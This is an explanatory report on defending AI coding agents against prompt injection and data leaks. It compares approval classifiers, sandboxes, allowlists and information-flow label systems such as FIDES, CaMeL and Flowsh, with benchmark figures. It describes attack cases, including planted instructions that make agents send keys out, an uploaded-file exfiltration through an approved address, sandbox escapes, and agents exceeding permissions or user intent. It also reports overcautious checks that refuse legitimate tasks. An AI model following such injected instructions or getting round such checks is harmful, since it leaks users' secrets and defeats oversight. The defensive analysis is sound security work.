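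In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who compare the old and new versions of the code approved four kinds of action less readily, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a comparison gives people something concrete to check. Most network requests offer no similar comparison, so the user sees an address and has to guess what data the agent has included.

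### Approval by a second model

Claude Code's auto mode first applies the user's rules. It then allows most reads and ordinary edits to project files, and sends nearly everything else to a separate model, the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier, and text in an issue or a web page can't reach it directly. If a planted instruction leads the agent to send .env to a stranger's server, the classifier receives a tool call that would send out keys, but no user message asking for it.

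Withholding the tools' output from the classifier reduces the influence of untrusted text but doesn't remove it, because the classifier still receives tool calls from an agent that has read the text. In terms of labels, the classifier's input is still untrusted. But if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell without the tools' output whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

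OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer in Codex, which users have to turn on, as a second agent that receives the relevant tool outputs as well as the messages and tool calls. Seeing those outputs lets it check where a name came from, but also exposes it to any instructions planted in them. It has less to review than Claude Code's classifier, because it judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox or to use tools that need approval. The operating system enforces the limits on everything else. When Claude Code runs in auto mode without its sandbox, the classifier is the main protection against a harmful shell command.

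Using a model to review an agent's actions avoids the problem of human fatigue during long sessions, but the model makes mistakes. In Anthropic's early tests, its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

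Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, later ran 720 prompt injection attempts against recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with every check turned off, so this result is weak evidence about the classifier. The effect of a reviewer is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% with its reviewer on.

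Anthropic's classifier also applies different rules to leaks and damage. A user can clear a block on overwriting a branch's history by naming the branch, but Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. To do that, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier also checks whether the destination of a change is public, private or trusted, since an upload that is routine for a private repository may be a leak for a public one. This resembles giving each sink a label, except that a model has to assess how sensitive the data is.

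### The defaults in terms of the two models

The common defaults for files, like the Windows sandbox for Codex, are close to Biba's ring policy with three levels. The project's source code is at the agent's level, and the protected paths are above it.

Makers can let agents edit source files partly because developers can undo the edits. On launch, Codex recommends allowing edits in a folder under version control and read-only access elsewhere. Anthropic likewise lets edits inside a project skip the classifier because the user can review them through version control. Version control can't undo the leak of a key, though the company can replace the key.

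Bell-LaPadula has no similar counterpart in the defaults, because the agents don't label data as secret or public. Codex's sandbox instead blocks network access whether or not the agent has read anything secret, which amounts to placing every session at the secret level from the start.

The same sandbox protects the Git hooks from the beginning, as if the context label were always (untrusted, secret). Nobody has to label any files, and label creep can't occur because the restrictions are already in place. But an agent that has read only public documentation still needs an exception to fetch another page.

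The user or a reviewing model decides whether to allow these exceptions. Approving a network request after the agent has read private code is declassification. If the agent has also read an issue filed by a stranger, robust declassification would forbid the request, whereas the products rely on the reviewer to notice that something is wrong.

The term "read-only" can also mislead, because it describes only integrity. On Windows, for example, Anthropic notes that opening a file at a network address can send the user's Windows credentials to the machine at that address. In Manual mode, Claude Code therefore asks the user before running an otherwise read-only command that uses such an address.

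An older version of the VS Code agent separates the two risks of fetching a web page, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. The user first approves contacting the site, which guards against sending it data, and then approves adding the page to the prompt, which guards against planted instructions. A company could let its agent contact a documentation site freely and still review every page that comes back. Microsoft plans to remove this version in February 2027, and the guide describes only site approval for its replacement.

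### When data leaves through an approved destination

Letting the agent read everything is safe only while the restrictions on outbound network traffic hold. Few setups block all outbound traffic, because the agent has to reach its model provider, and many jobs also need a code host or package registry. The usual solution is an allowlist of permitted destinations.

Anthropic describes how a list of approved sites failed to protect files in Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Cowork ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and could reach only the sites on the list. The list included Anthropic's own service, which Cowork can't work without. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload other files to an attacker's account on that service. The network filter let the files through because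 the service's address was approved.

Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is a "capability grant", meaning it permits every function available at that address. The company had approved the address so the agent could reach its model, but this also permitted uploads to any customer's account. Data sent to the address could therefore reach many different sets of readers, and the filter couldn't distinguish between them.

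Anthropic fixed this by checking whose account a request uses. A filter inside the virtual machine now passes only requests that carry the session's own credential. The filter is there because Anthropic's servers couldn't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request.

Any site where strangers can hold accounts raises the same problem. On GitHub, for example, an agent that can push to the company's private repository may also be able to post in a public one. Copilot's sandbox partly addresses this by restricting a Git credential to its original host and repository path. An agent with open internet access can still send data somewhere that needs no credential or accepts one supplied by the attacker.

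A reviewing model might have noticed the upload, but it can't replace limits on what the agent can access. In an internal test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like ordinary work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude Code followed the instruction in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that compares actions with the user's request has little basis for flagging a leak that the request itself asks for. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the network and on readable files would reliably have stopped the leak.

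### When trusted programs run the agent's files

A narrow write permission is safe only if no trusted program later runs what the agent wrote. In July 2026, researchers found that four coding agents could write files that trusted programs outside the sandbox later ran, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

Protected paths are the makers' main defence against this. Cursor, for instance, always blocks its sandboxed agent from changing certain settings files, including those of VS Code and Claude Code. A developer may use several of these tools on one project, and a file that is harmless to one may contain commands that another runs. Any list of protected paths can become outdated, because a newly installed tool may run a file that is not on the list.

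The agents also treat the .git folder differently. Codex makes it read-only, and Claude Code sends changes there to its classifier. Copilot's sandbox leaves it writable because Git needs to write there to record a change. A maker could protect the hooks and still let Git record changes, but only by setting permissions for individual parts of the folder.

Another defence is to put stricter limits on what the trusted program runs. Claude Code itself needed this repair. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. It fixed them by making Claude Code wait for that agreement before reading and acting on the project's configuration. VS Code similarly disables features that can run a project's code until the user trusts the folder. But that decision covers the whole folder, including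 files that an agent adds later and the user has never reviewed.

Neither defence covers ordinary source code, which the agent has to be able to change. Running the agent's version of the tests inside the sandbox until someone has reviewed the change would at least stop that code from running with the developer's own permissions. Claude Code's classifier checks later, when the agent commits or pushes a change, and blocks changes that would send secrets out when they run, such as a new step in an automated build that sends a key to an unfamiliar site.

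### Hiding secrets or stopping them from leaving

A company can protect its secrets either by keeping them out of the agent's reach or by letting the agent read them but preventing it from sending them. Hiding them works well for passwords and keys, because the agent rarely needs to see their values. OpenAI lets Codex users make chosen files unreadable to the agent while leaving the rest of the workspace writable. The cloud version of Codex makes environment secrets available during installation and removes them before the agent starts.

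Hiding a file from a coding agent requires blocking every way the agent can read it. According to the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, the sandbox's read restrictions apply to shell commands but not to the built-in tool for reading files, which follows separate permission rules. A company that wants to hide .env therefore needs both a sandbox restriction and a permission rule.

Some programs need a key to run, and Copilot's sandbox lets them use it without seeing it. The program receives a placeholder, and a separate program outside the sandbox inserts the real key only into requests to approved hosts. Even if a prompt-injected agent prints everything it can read, it can reveal only the placeholder. It can still use the key at an approved host, however, so it could delete a database if the key allows that.

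Copilot's sandbox uses placeholders for Git and GitHub credentials by default, but other secrets have less protection. The default settings let commands read developer tools' configuration, including the access tokens that package managers store there. They also allow outbound connections, so a prompt-injected agent could read such a token and send it out. A user can prevent this by withdrawing access to the configuration, which may break some installations, or by limiting the destinations of outbound connections.

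The company has to protect its source code by controlling egress, because it can't hide code that the agent must read to fix the bug. Controlling egress also protects any secret that nobody remembered to hide, such as a customer's name in a test file, but it prevents the agent from freely looking things up. Codex eases this restriction by searching an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, so a search doesn't contact a stranger's server. OpenAI still warns users to treat the results as untrusted.

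For the bug fix, the company could hide the .env file, supply placeholders for any keys the tests need, and block all network access except to the model provider and the private repository. The network rule for the provider would have to check the account as well as the address, as Cowork's filter now does. A prompt-injected agent then could not read the keys or send the source code to a stranger, but it could still put a back door in the patch.

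## Tracking both labels through the agent's context

Codex's sandbox applies the same limits regardless of what the agent has read. An agent program that tracked what the agent had read could apply each restriction only when needed. Microsoft's FIDES does this with a context label, which is the join of the labels of everything in the agent's prompt.

### A check before every tool call

Costa and colleagues add labels to the usual agent loop:

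1. The context label starts as (trusted, public), which covers the system's instructions and the user's request.
2. Each tool result arrives with an integrity label and a confidentiality label.
3. The agent program adds the result to the prompt and joins its label to the context label.
4. When the model requests a tool call, the program gives the context label to the request and to every argument the model wrote.
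5. The program compares these labels with the tool's policy and runs the tool only if they satisfy it.

The model takes no part in the last step, so text that misleads the model can't change the outcome of the check.

Small wrapper functions around the tools assign the labels. A wrapper for email can mark the body of a message as untrusted and record the sender and recipients as its permitted readers. A wrapper for GitHub could mark an issue's number as trusted and its text as untrusted. The checks are only as reliable as these labels, and FIDES also depends on the tools and their descriptions being trustworthy.

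FIDES has two basic policies:

- **Trusted action.** A consequential action may go ahead only if the model chose it in a trusted context and its arguments are trusted.
- **Permitted readers.** A tool may send data only if everyone who can see the destination is in the data's reader set.

The readers policy limits what the agent can leak, but it doesn't stop a planted instruction from making the agent act. The trusted-action policy by itself gives a form of robust declassification, because secret data can leave only when nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it. A company can require both policies for tools that send data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) requires only one of the two, so an agent in a trusted context may send secret data to anybody.

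Even under the readers policy, an outsider who can watch the agent's tool calls may learn a little about secret data from which calls it makes. The policy only prevents the data from going directly into a forbidden message. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would in effect ban every publicly visible call after the agent had read a secret.

### One issue taints the rest of the session

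Untrusted text "taints" the context, meaning it makes the context label untrusted. The table shows the bug fix under the rule that a tool may send data if it meets either policy. As before, an untrusted agent may edit the working copy but not a Git hook, so only the hook edit counts as consequential.

| Event | Label of the new text | Context label afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer asks for the fix | (trusted, public) | (trusted, public) | |
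| The agent reads the source code | (trusted, secret) | (trusted, secret) | Allowed |
| It reads a saved copy of the issue | (untrusted, public) | (untrusted, secret) | Allowed |
| It edits the working copy | | (untrusted, secret) | Allowed |
| It tries to look up a public documentation page | | (untrusted, secret) | Refused |
| The developer asks it to add a code formatter to the Git hook | (trusted, public) | (untrusted, secret) | |
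| It tries to edit the hook | | (untrusted, secret) | Refused |

The last refusal blocks a change that the developer requested and that is unrelated to the issue. The program can't determine whether the edit follows the developer's request or a line hidden in the issue, because both are in the prompt. This is label creep, and it lasts until the agent restarts with an empty prompt.

In an ordinary program, a tool can follow a value from one variable to the next and label each result accordingly. A language model processes all its input together, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes tracking labels through a model as an open problem. For now, it is safest to assume that every input influenced the output and to give the output all their labels.

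The same paper suggests that researchers could estimate how much information an output carries about each input, remove an input and see whether the agent's actions change, or trace an input's influence inside the model.

Some systems already try to drop inputs that did not influence the response. Costa and colleagues describe permissive flow analysis, a method by Siddiqui and colleagues. It looks for the messages that influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. If the model can write the hook edit from the developer's request without the issue, the edit can count as trusted. The RTBAS system estimates influence from the model's attention (how strongly it draws on each part of its input) or uses a second model to judge it.

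Errors in these estimates can lead the system to keep an irrelevant input and refuse a harmless action, or to drop an input that mattered and treat an untrusted influence as trusted. Generating the response again gives some protection against the second error, because the prompt that produces the final answer no longer contains the dropped text.

### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

Another remedy is to keep untrusted text out of the main prompt. Willison proposed a two-model pattern for this in 2023. One model, the planner, chooses the tool calls but doesn't see the untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The agent program stores the text in a labelled variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.

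Suppose the developer asks for a summary of the issue in the team channel:

1. The planner calls the tool that reads the issue. The program stores the text as `#issue_0` and shows the planner that name.
2. The planner asks for a summary of `#issue_0`. The quarantined model writes it, and the program stores it as `#summary_0`, which is also untrusted.
3. The planner calls the messaging tool with the team channel as the destination and `#summary_0` as the message. The program inserts the actual text just before it runs the tool.

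The planner's context stays trusted. The company can require a trusted decision and a trusted destination for messages while accepting untrusted content. A planted instruction can still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty, but it can't change who receives it.

FIDES hides data in a variable only if showing it would raise the context label, so the planner still sees trusted details such as the issue's number. The planner can read the variable when it needs the text, but doing so raises the label.

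#### Answers restricted to a few values

Sometimes the planner needs only one fact about the hidden text. FIDES lets it query the quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list. Software forces the model's output into that form. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among k values carries at most log₂ k bits. If the program has eight modules, the answer to "Which module does the issue concern?" carries at most three bits, too few to contain a planted command.

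FIDES adds the type of the answer to its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no but refuse untrusted free text. Accepting the yes or no is a limited endorsement, which is safe only if every possible answer leads to an acceptable action, because a stranger may control the answer the planner gets. Choosing the wrong module wastes some time, but a wrong answer to "Should the certificate check be turned off?" could do serious damage. Repeated answers can also carry more information together than a single answer does.

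Restricted answers don't carry enough information for most of the bug fix. The agent has to understand what the customer saw, compare it with the code and decide where to look next. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent, because the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the tools return.

#### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses the two models more strictly. The planner turns the user's request into a complete program before it sees any tool results. An interpreter runs the program, which calls the quarantined model to extract information from untrusted text. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy on which values it accepts. An issue can't add a step to the program, because the planner finishes before anything reads the issue.

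For the bug fix, such a program could read the issue, ask the quarantined model for a corrected file, run the tests and repeat these steps if the tests failed. But the planner couldn't read the failure and decide to investigate a library it hadn't thought of, which programmers often have to do. Setting the steps in advance also doesn't make the patch safe, because if the policy accepts untrusted text in the working copy, a planted instruction can still lead the quarantined model to put a back door there.

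### Subagents that lose their privileges

A quarantined model without tools can't investigate a bug. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) instead gives the untrusted text to a subagent, a separate run of the model with its own starting prompt and access to tools. In the paper's system, Elba, the agent writes its actions as short Haskell programs. A type checker rejects any program that uses operations that aren't permitted, and an existing Haskell library tracks both labels while the program runs.

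The subagent follows a low-water-mark rule. When it reads untrusted data, its privileges fall to those of the data's source. It can still use its tools, but only for actions that its new label permits. It returns its result as a labelled value, which the main agent can pass on without reading.

In the bug fix, a subagent could read the issue, explore the code, edit the working copy and run the tests. It would lose permission to edit the hook as soon as it read the issue. The main agent would keep that permission and could add the formatter when the developer asked for it. But if the main agent read the subagent's explanation of the bug, it would become untrusted too.

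Using subagents overcomes much of Biba's objection to the low-water mark, because a subagent can lose its permissions without stopping the main agent, and the subagent's prompt disappears when it finishes.

### Plans that avoid needless taint

The planner in FIDES isn't shown the policies that the program enforces, so it may open a variable it doesn't need, after which the program blocks its next action. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES to avoid this. Prudentia shows the planner the context label and each tool's policy, and requires it to state why it needs to open a variable and what it will do afterwards.

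Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse untrusted text instead of approving each action that follows. If an email lists ten jobs that each require a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once or approve ten actions. If the planner needs the text only to answer a question, it can open the variable without asking, because no consequential action will follow. Kolluri and colleagues left out a similar option for declassification. They argue that whether private data may be released depends on the situation, so the user should judge each message separately.

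A single endorsement takes less of the user's attention, but a mistake has larger consequences. A user who endorsed the Gemini CLI issue based on its web page would have marked its hidden instruction as trusted for the rest of the session. An endorsement request should therefore show the raw text. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these requests to later work, but suggest showing the labels and the data's origin.

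### Labels that outlast a request

Starting with an empty prompt removes the taint only if the agent hasn't saved anything from the earlier session. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember the details. An attacker has put a false account number in the invoice. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent saved the number without its label, the payment appears to be based on trusted data. A coding agent could make the same mistake with a build command copied from an issue into its notes.

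SPA stores each result with its label and a description that the planner wrote before the tool ran. On Tuesday, the planner receives the description but not the account number. The program retrieves the number with its original label and blocks the payment because the label marks the number as untrusted.

Like CaMeL, SPA has the planner write a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. An ordinary program then works out the label of every value in the plan and rejects the whole plan if any step breaks a policy. It also labels actions according to the decisions that lead to them. If a plan edits the installer only when the issue mentions Windows, the edit is untrusted even if it contains no text from the issue. SPA makes no exception for restricted answers, and it doesn't let the planner revise a rejected plan, because attackers might exploit the repeated attempts.

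### What the tests found

Most published measurements use AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks involving email and calendars, Slack messages, travel and banking. The benchmark plants instructions in the data the agent reads. In the table, each arrow runs from the comparison agent to the system under test. The approval figures are totals over all the tasks the agent completed.

| System | Measured by | Test and model | Compared with | Tasks completed | Successful attacks | Human approvals |
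|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Basic agent with the same label checks | 42% → 50% | None → none | Not measured |
| FIDES | Kolluri and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-5 | Basic agent with label checks | 43.4% → 57.1% without approvals | None, by design | 40.4 → 41.3 |
| Prudentia | Kolluri and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-5 | FIDES | 57.1% → 72.7% without approvals | None, by design | 41.3 → 7.3 |
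| CaMeL | Zhou and colleagues | AgentDojo's Slack tasks, four models | CaMeL without policies | 13–17 → 4–6 of 21 | None → none | Not measured |
| Elba | Zhou and colleagues | The same | Elba without policies | 14–18 → 8–10 of 21 | None → none | Not measured |
| SPA | Girrens and Wang | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 nano | SPA without label checks | 53.0% → 29.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% | Not measured |
| SPA | Girrens and Wang | AgentDojo tasks split over several requests | SPA without label checks | 62.5% → 35.3% | 0.3% → 0.2% | Not measured |

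#### The cost in completed tasks

The first row shows FIDES's gain over a basic agent that already has label checks. Without any checks, the basic agent completed an average of 84% of the tasks across the four settings, about 34 percentage points more than FIDES with its checks on. Attacks succeeded 152 times against the unchecked basic agent, 21 times against FIDES with its checks off, and never against FIDES with its checks on. Hiding text in variables therefore prevented most of the successful attacks, and the checks prevented the rest.

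That zero also depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted whenever an AgentDojo attack used it, so the system knew every place where an attack could appear, which a company would not know. The test also left out restricted answers because few of the tasks needed them.

FIDES failed some tasks because it is designed to refuse them. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which looks exactly like a prompt injection. A coding agent does something similar when it follows the steps in a bug report.

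SPA's label checks reduced task completion for the same reason. They stopped about 53% of all attempts on the single-request tasks, typically because a plan used an untrusted result in an action that required trusted data. Girrens and Wang suggest checking each argument separately or allowing limited endorsements, which might let the agent complete some of these tasks.

With their policies on, CaMeL and Elba also completed far fewer tasks. Elba completed about twice as many as CaMeL, probably because its subagents can react to what they read. It also took about three times as long because those subagents make extra model calls.

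#### What the attack figures mean

The low attack rates in the newer tests are weak evidence of how well the label checks work. Zhou and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, and all four models resisted every ordinary attack even without policies. SPA without label checks let through only 0.4% of the attacks, partly because its planner never saw the tools' output. The 0.2% in SPA's last row comes from two runs in which AgentDojo recorded a successful attack although SPA had rejected the plan.

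Zhou and colleagues therefore tried a harsher test. Whenever a subagent received a planted instruction, they removed the rest of its prompt, leaving it only the attacker's text to follow. Between 16% and 42% of the attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. This test is more informative for a company worried about a new attack, because it measures what happens if the model fails.

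#### Fewer requests for approval

Kolluri and colleagues argue that labels reduce how often an agent must ask for approval, a benefit that comparisons with an unchecked agent don't show. Many real agents ask a person to approve every consequential action, whereas an agent with labels has to ask only when an action breaks a policy. With GPT-5, a basic agent that asked about every consequential action needed 52 approvals across the benchmark. Label checks alone reduced this to about 40 without reducing the number of tasks completed, and Prudentia needed about 7.

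Fewer requests could matter a good deal if they lead people to read each one more carefully. Kolluri and colleagues count no successful attacks on AgentDojo because they assume that a person would stop every action that came from a planted instruction. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, even early in a session.

Prudentia also depends on a capable planner. With the older GPT-4o, it completed 42.5% of tasks without approval, compared with 50.3% for FIDES, and needed more approvals. It cost about 4 to 6 US cents per task with that model, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the basic agent with label checks. Current models are stronger than any tested here and may use the variables better, but they can't avoid refusals that the policy requires.

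#### Office work and coding

None of these systems has a published result for fixing bugs. In many of AgentDojo's office and personal tasks, the planner can choose its actions without reading the untrusted text. Only 5% of the email and calendar tasks and 10% of the travel tasks are data-dependent, compared with over 40% for banking and Slack. The bug fix is data-dependent almost from start to finish, so its completion rate could be lower under the same policies. It could also be higher if the company allows untrusted edits to a working copy, since AgentDojo has few actions that someone can review and undo before they take effect.

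Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark that includes a simulated copy of the code-hosting site GitLab. Planted instructions diverted a basic agent in 15% to 29% of the GitLab cases but never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. The legitimate tasks in WASP are posting a comment or upvoting a post. The agent can do both without reading the hidden text, so this result covers only the easiest part of a programmer's work.

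### Leaks without tampering

An agent can also leak data when nobody has planted an instruction or tampered with its tools. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, studied personal assistants that hold private records and deal with other people. In their main example, Jane's assistant knows the mental health diagnosis of a man named Mark, and Mark's former wife, Emily, wants to find out what it is. She tries three approaches:

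- She creates a shared page with a blank section and asks the assistant to contribute its notes.
- She lists true and false statements about Mark and asks the assistant to delete the false ones. Whatever remains is true.
- She asks the assistant by email to reply only with the word "completed", while a shared page asks it for the full details.

The assistant had instructions to verify identities and obtain consent before answering a request for information. These approaches still extracted 43.8% to 75.6% of the sensitive items, because the model didn't recognise them as requests for information. Earlier attacks on the same defence had extracted at most 3.0%. The tests used DeepSeek-V3.2, and newer models may do better.

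A contractor might similarly post a half-completed configuration file in a public issue and ask a coding agent to correct the wrong server names. If the company labels the contractor's messages as trusted, the agent's context stays trusted, so the trusted-action policy permits the reply. The rule that allows an action when either policy permits it would also allow the reply. Only a separate check on who may read the server names would stop the agent from leaking them.

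The list of statements about Mark also shows that deleting text can convey information. A check on readers has to treat every change to a shared page, including a deletion, as a message to everyone who can see the page.

Shim and colleagues built such a check into FlowSeal, a program that intercepts every tool call. It labels records by owner and tracks which ones the assistant has read. Before the assistant writes to someone who isn't allowed to see those records, a separate model compares the proposed text with them and decides whether it reveals anything. FlowSeal reduced leaks from the three approaches to between 0.5% and 2.3%, while the assistant completed 72.4% of its harmless tasks.

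Shim and colleagues also tested FlowSeal without the separate model. When FlowSeal blocked every message to an unapproved recipient after the assistant had read a private record, leaks in the shared-notes test stayed at 1.3%. But the assistant completed none of its harmless tasks, partly because the simulated owners ignored every request for permission. When FlowSeal allowed all such messages, the assistant completed 79.4% of the tasks, but 24.9% of the sensitive items leaked.

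FlowSeal was also cautious when sharing was proper. In a test where the owner would consent if asked, it disclosed the requested records in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for the assistant that relied on its prompt. It often didn't ask the owner.

FIDES checks its policies in ordinary code before each tool call. Shim and colleagues, who didn't test FIDES, say instead that its model enforces the policies, and they argue that this would make it vulnerable. With correct labels, though, its readers policy would block a tool call that put Mark's diagnosis on a page that Emily can open, however she worded the request.

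## Tracking both labels through the shell

FIDES and similar systems work best with tools whose effects are known in advance. An email tool, for example, takes a recipient and a message, and the agent program can check their labels against a policy before it sends anything. But coding agents do much of their work through the shell, where a single call can start any program on the machine, and the effects often can't be predicted from the text of the command.

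The command `npm test` runs whatever the project's files define as its tests. Those tests might open .env, write a log or contact a server, and their behavior might change after the agent edits a test file. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes an agent that runs the same upload command twice. The first upload sends a harmless report. The agent then copies the company's private inventory into the report file, so the second upload leaks the inventory.

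Running the command and watching it isn't safe on an ordinary machine either, because the monitor may detect a leak only after the data has left. A crude alternative is to assume that every command has read something secret and something untrusted, and to ask for approval each time. This is safe if somebody reads the requests, but it brings back the problem that people stop reading them when there are so many.

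### What Flowsh observes

Flowsh, the shell that Kim and colleagues built, labels each command by what it opens while running. It runs the command in a sandbox that can reach the outside only through files and the network, and it monitors both. A small program inside the Linux kernel records every file that the command and its subprocesses open for reading or execute, and every folder they list. All network traffic must pass through a proxy outside the sandbox, which identifies each server the command contacts.

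Flowsh then computes a label for the command c:

label(c) = context ⊔ arguments ⊔ files opened ⊔ servers contacted

- The context label comes from the agent, because anything in its prompt may have influenced the command it wrote.
- The arguments matter when the agent passes hidden text by the name of a variable, as in FIDES. Their label covers the text that the program inserts.
- The last two terms are the joins of the labels of every file opened and every server contacted.

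Suppose the agent has read only the customer's issue, so its context label is (untrusted, public). The agent then runs the tests, which open the private source code, labelled (trusted, secret). The test command's label is then (untrusted, secret), and Flowsh gives that label to the command's output and to every file the command changes.

Flowsh counts a file as read in full if the command opens it for reading, even if the command never reads the contents, because Flowsh doesn't analyse what a program does with its inputs. If the kernel monitor produces records faster than Flowsh can process them, Flowsh pauses the command to catch up. If it still loses a record, it treats the command as if it may have read any file and gives the command the most restrictive label.

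An older system called Flume also tracked labels on Linux, but it enforced its rules when a program read data. It blocked a program from opening a secret file while the program had a public network connection, even if the program never used that connection again. Flowsh allows the read and checks the label when the command later tries to change a file or contact a server.

### Labels that stay with files

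Flowsh stores labels in each file's extended attributes, which are metadata that Linux can keep alongside the file's contents. Labels therefore survive a new session or a restart, and they apply whichever path a program uses to reach the file. Each folder also has a label for the names of the files in it, since a program could hide a key in a file name. Commands in the sandbox can't change any of these labels.

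When an agent copies a build command from an issue into its notes, the notes become untrusted. Any later agent that opens them also becomes untrusted.

Stored labels also make label creep last longer. When a command changes an existing file, Flowsh joins the file's old label with the command's label. If the agent reads the issue and then edits a source file, the file becomes untrusted, and so does every agent that later opens it. Approval doesn't reset the label. If a user approves an untrusted change to a Git hook, Flowsh applies the change but still marks the hook as untrusted. Flowsh does accept label changes from programs outside the sandbox, so a company's review software could mark a file as trusted after someone checks it.

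### Files without labels

None of a company's files have labels when it first installs Flowsh, so Flowsh gives unlabelled files a default label from its configuration. Kim and colleagues use (untrusted, readable only by the user) in their example, which is the most restrictive choice for both integrity and confidentiality.

The default still matters after the first day. Git doesn't record extended attributes, and it usually replaces a file when it updates it, so files that change when a developer pulls colleagues' work outside Flowsh lose their labels.

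The two parts of the default fail in different ways. The table is based on a policy with robust declassification, which lets an agent in a trusted context send secret data.

| Default label | What can go wrong | Cost when the file is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| (untrusted, secret) | No mistake in the dangerous direction | After opening the file, the agent needs approval to change a hook or contact a public site |
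| (trusted, secret) | A downloaded file with planted instructions counts as trusted, so the agent may change hooks and send secrets | Little |
| (untrusted, public) | An unlabelled .env counts as public, so the agent may send it anywhere | The agent needs approval to change a hook |
| (trusted, public) | Both kinds of mistake | None |

A wrong default for trust can therefore cause a leak as well as corruption. A company that finds the strict default too inconvenient would do better to label its source folders as trusted than to trust every unknown file by default.

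In Tether, users assign labels by file path instead, with a default for everything their rules don't match. Its inventory example marks the inventory file as sensitive and everything else as public. That default is convenient for a demonstration but would be risky on a machine where nobody knows where all the keys are.

### Changes that can wait and requests that can't

Flowsh checks files and network requests at different times because it can discard a file change but can't recall a request.

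While a command runs, its file changes go into a temporary layer over the real files. The command can read its own changes, but no other program on the machine can, so a hook the agent has just planted can't run yet. When the command finishes, Flowsh compares the command's final label with the policy for each changed file. If the policy allows every change, Flowsh applies them without asking the user. Otherwise, it shows the user which files the policy protects and asks for one decision on the whole command.

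If the user refuses, Flowsh discards all the changes, including those the policy would have allowed, because applying only some of them could break the project. For example, a command might rename an ordinary file and update its name in a protected settings file. If Flowsh kept only the rename, the settings would refer to a file that no longer exists.

The proxy checks each network request before forwarding it. It first pauses the command and processes any outstanding records of opened files, so that the label includes everything the command has read so far. If the policy forbids the request, the proxy blocks it and the command continues with an error. The agent then learns which server was blocked and can ask for approval to try again. Each approval covers one command and only data with the label the user approved.

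Flowsh also checks requests that only fetch a page. Kim and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI agents had permission only to read the web but wrote to a public wiki and communicated with other agents.

Both corruption and leaks can be reversible or irreversible. If an agent deletes a remote database, no temporary layer on the developer's machine will bring the data back. But if a command copies a key into a file that a colleague may read, Flowsh can still discard the copy when the command ends. A company therefore has to consider which labels each sink may accept and whether the check can wait until the command ends.

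### One configuration with separate defaults

The example configuration gives each sink the most restrictive label it may accept. More specific rules override general ones.

| Sink | Label it may accept | What this blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Any file | (trusted, secret) | Changes under untrusted influence |
| Working folder and temporary folder | (untrusted, secret) | Nothing |
| Git hooks and similar files in the working folder | (trusted, secret) | Changes under untrusted influence |
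| Any network server | (untrusted, public) or (trusted, secret) | Requests that are both untrusted and secret |
| Alice's server | (untrusted, readable by the user and Alice) or (trusted, secret) | Untrusted requests containing data that Alice may not read |

The rules for files ignore secrecy, and the general rule for servers blocks only the combination of secret and untrusted. The default for changing files outside the working folder is therefore stricter than the default for sending data. For example, an agent that has read only a public issue may contact any website, but it may not edit the user's shell settings.

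Reading is unrestricted unless the user blocks a path completely, as the example does for the folder that holds login keys.

In the bug fix, suppose the company has labelled its source code and .env as trusted and secret:

| Command | Command's label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the issue | (untrusted, public) | Allowed |
| Look up a documentation page | (untrusted, public) | Allowed |
| Run the tests, which open the source code and .env | (untrusted, secret) | Log saved in the working folder |
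| Edit a source file | (untrusted, secret) | Applied |
| Look up another documentation page | (untrusted, secret) | Not sent unless the user approves |
| Run a script that edits a source file and a Git hook | (untrusted, secret) | Both changes wait for approval |
| In a new session, open the edited source file and look up a page | (untrusted, secret) | Not sent unless the user approves |

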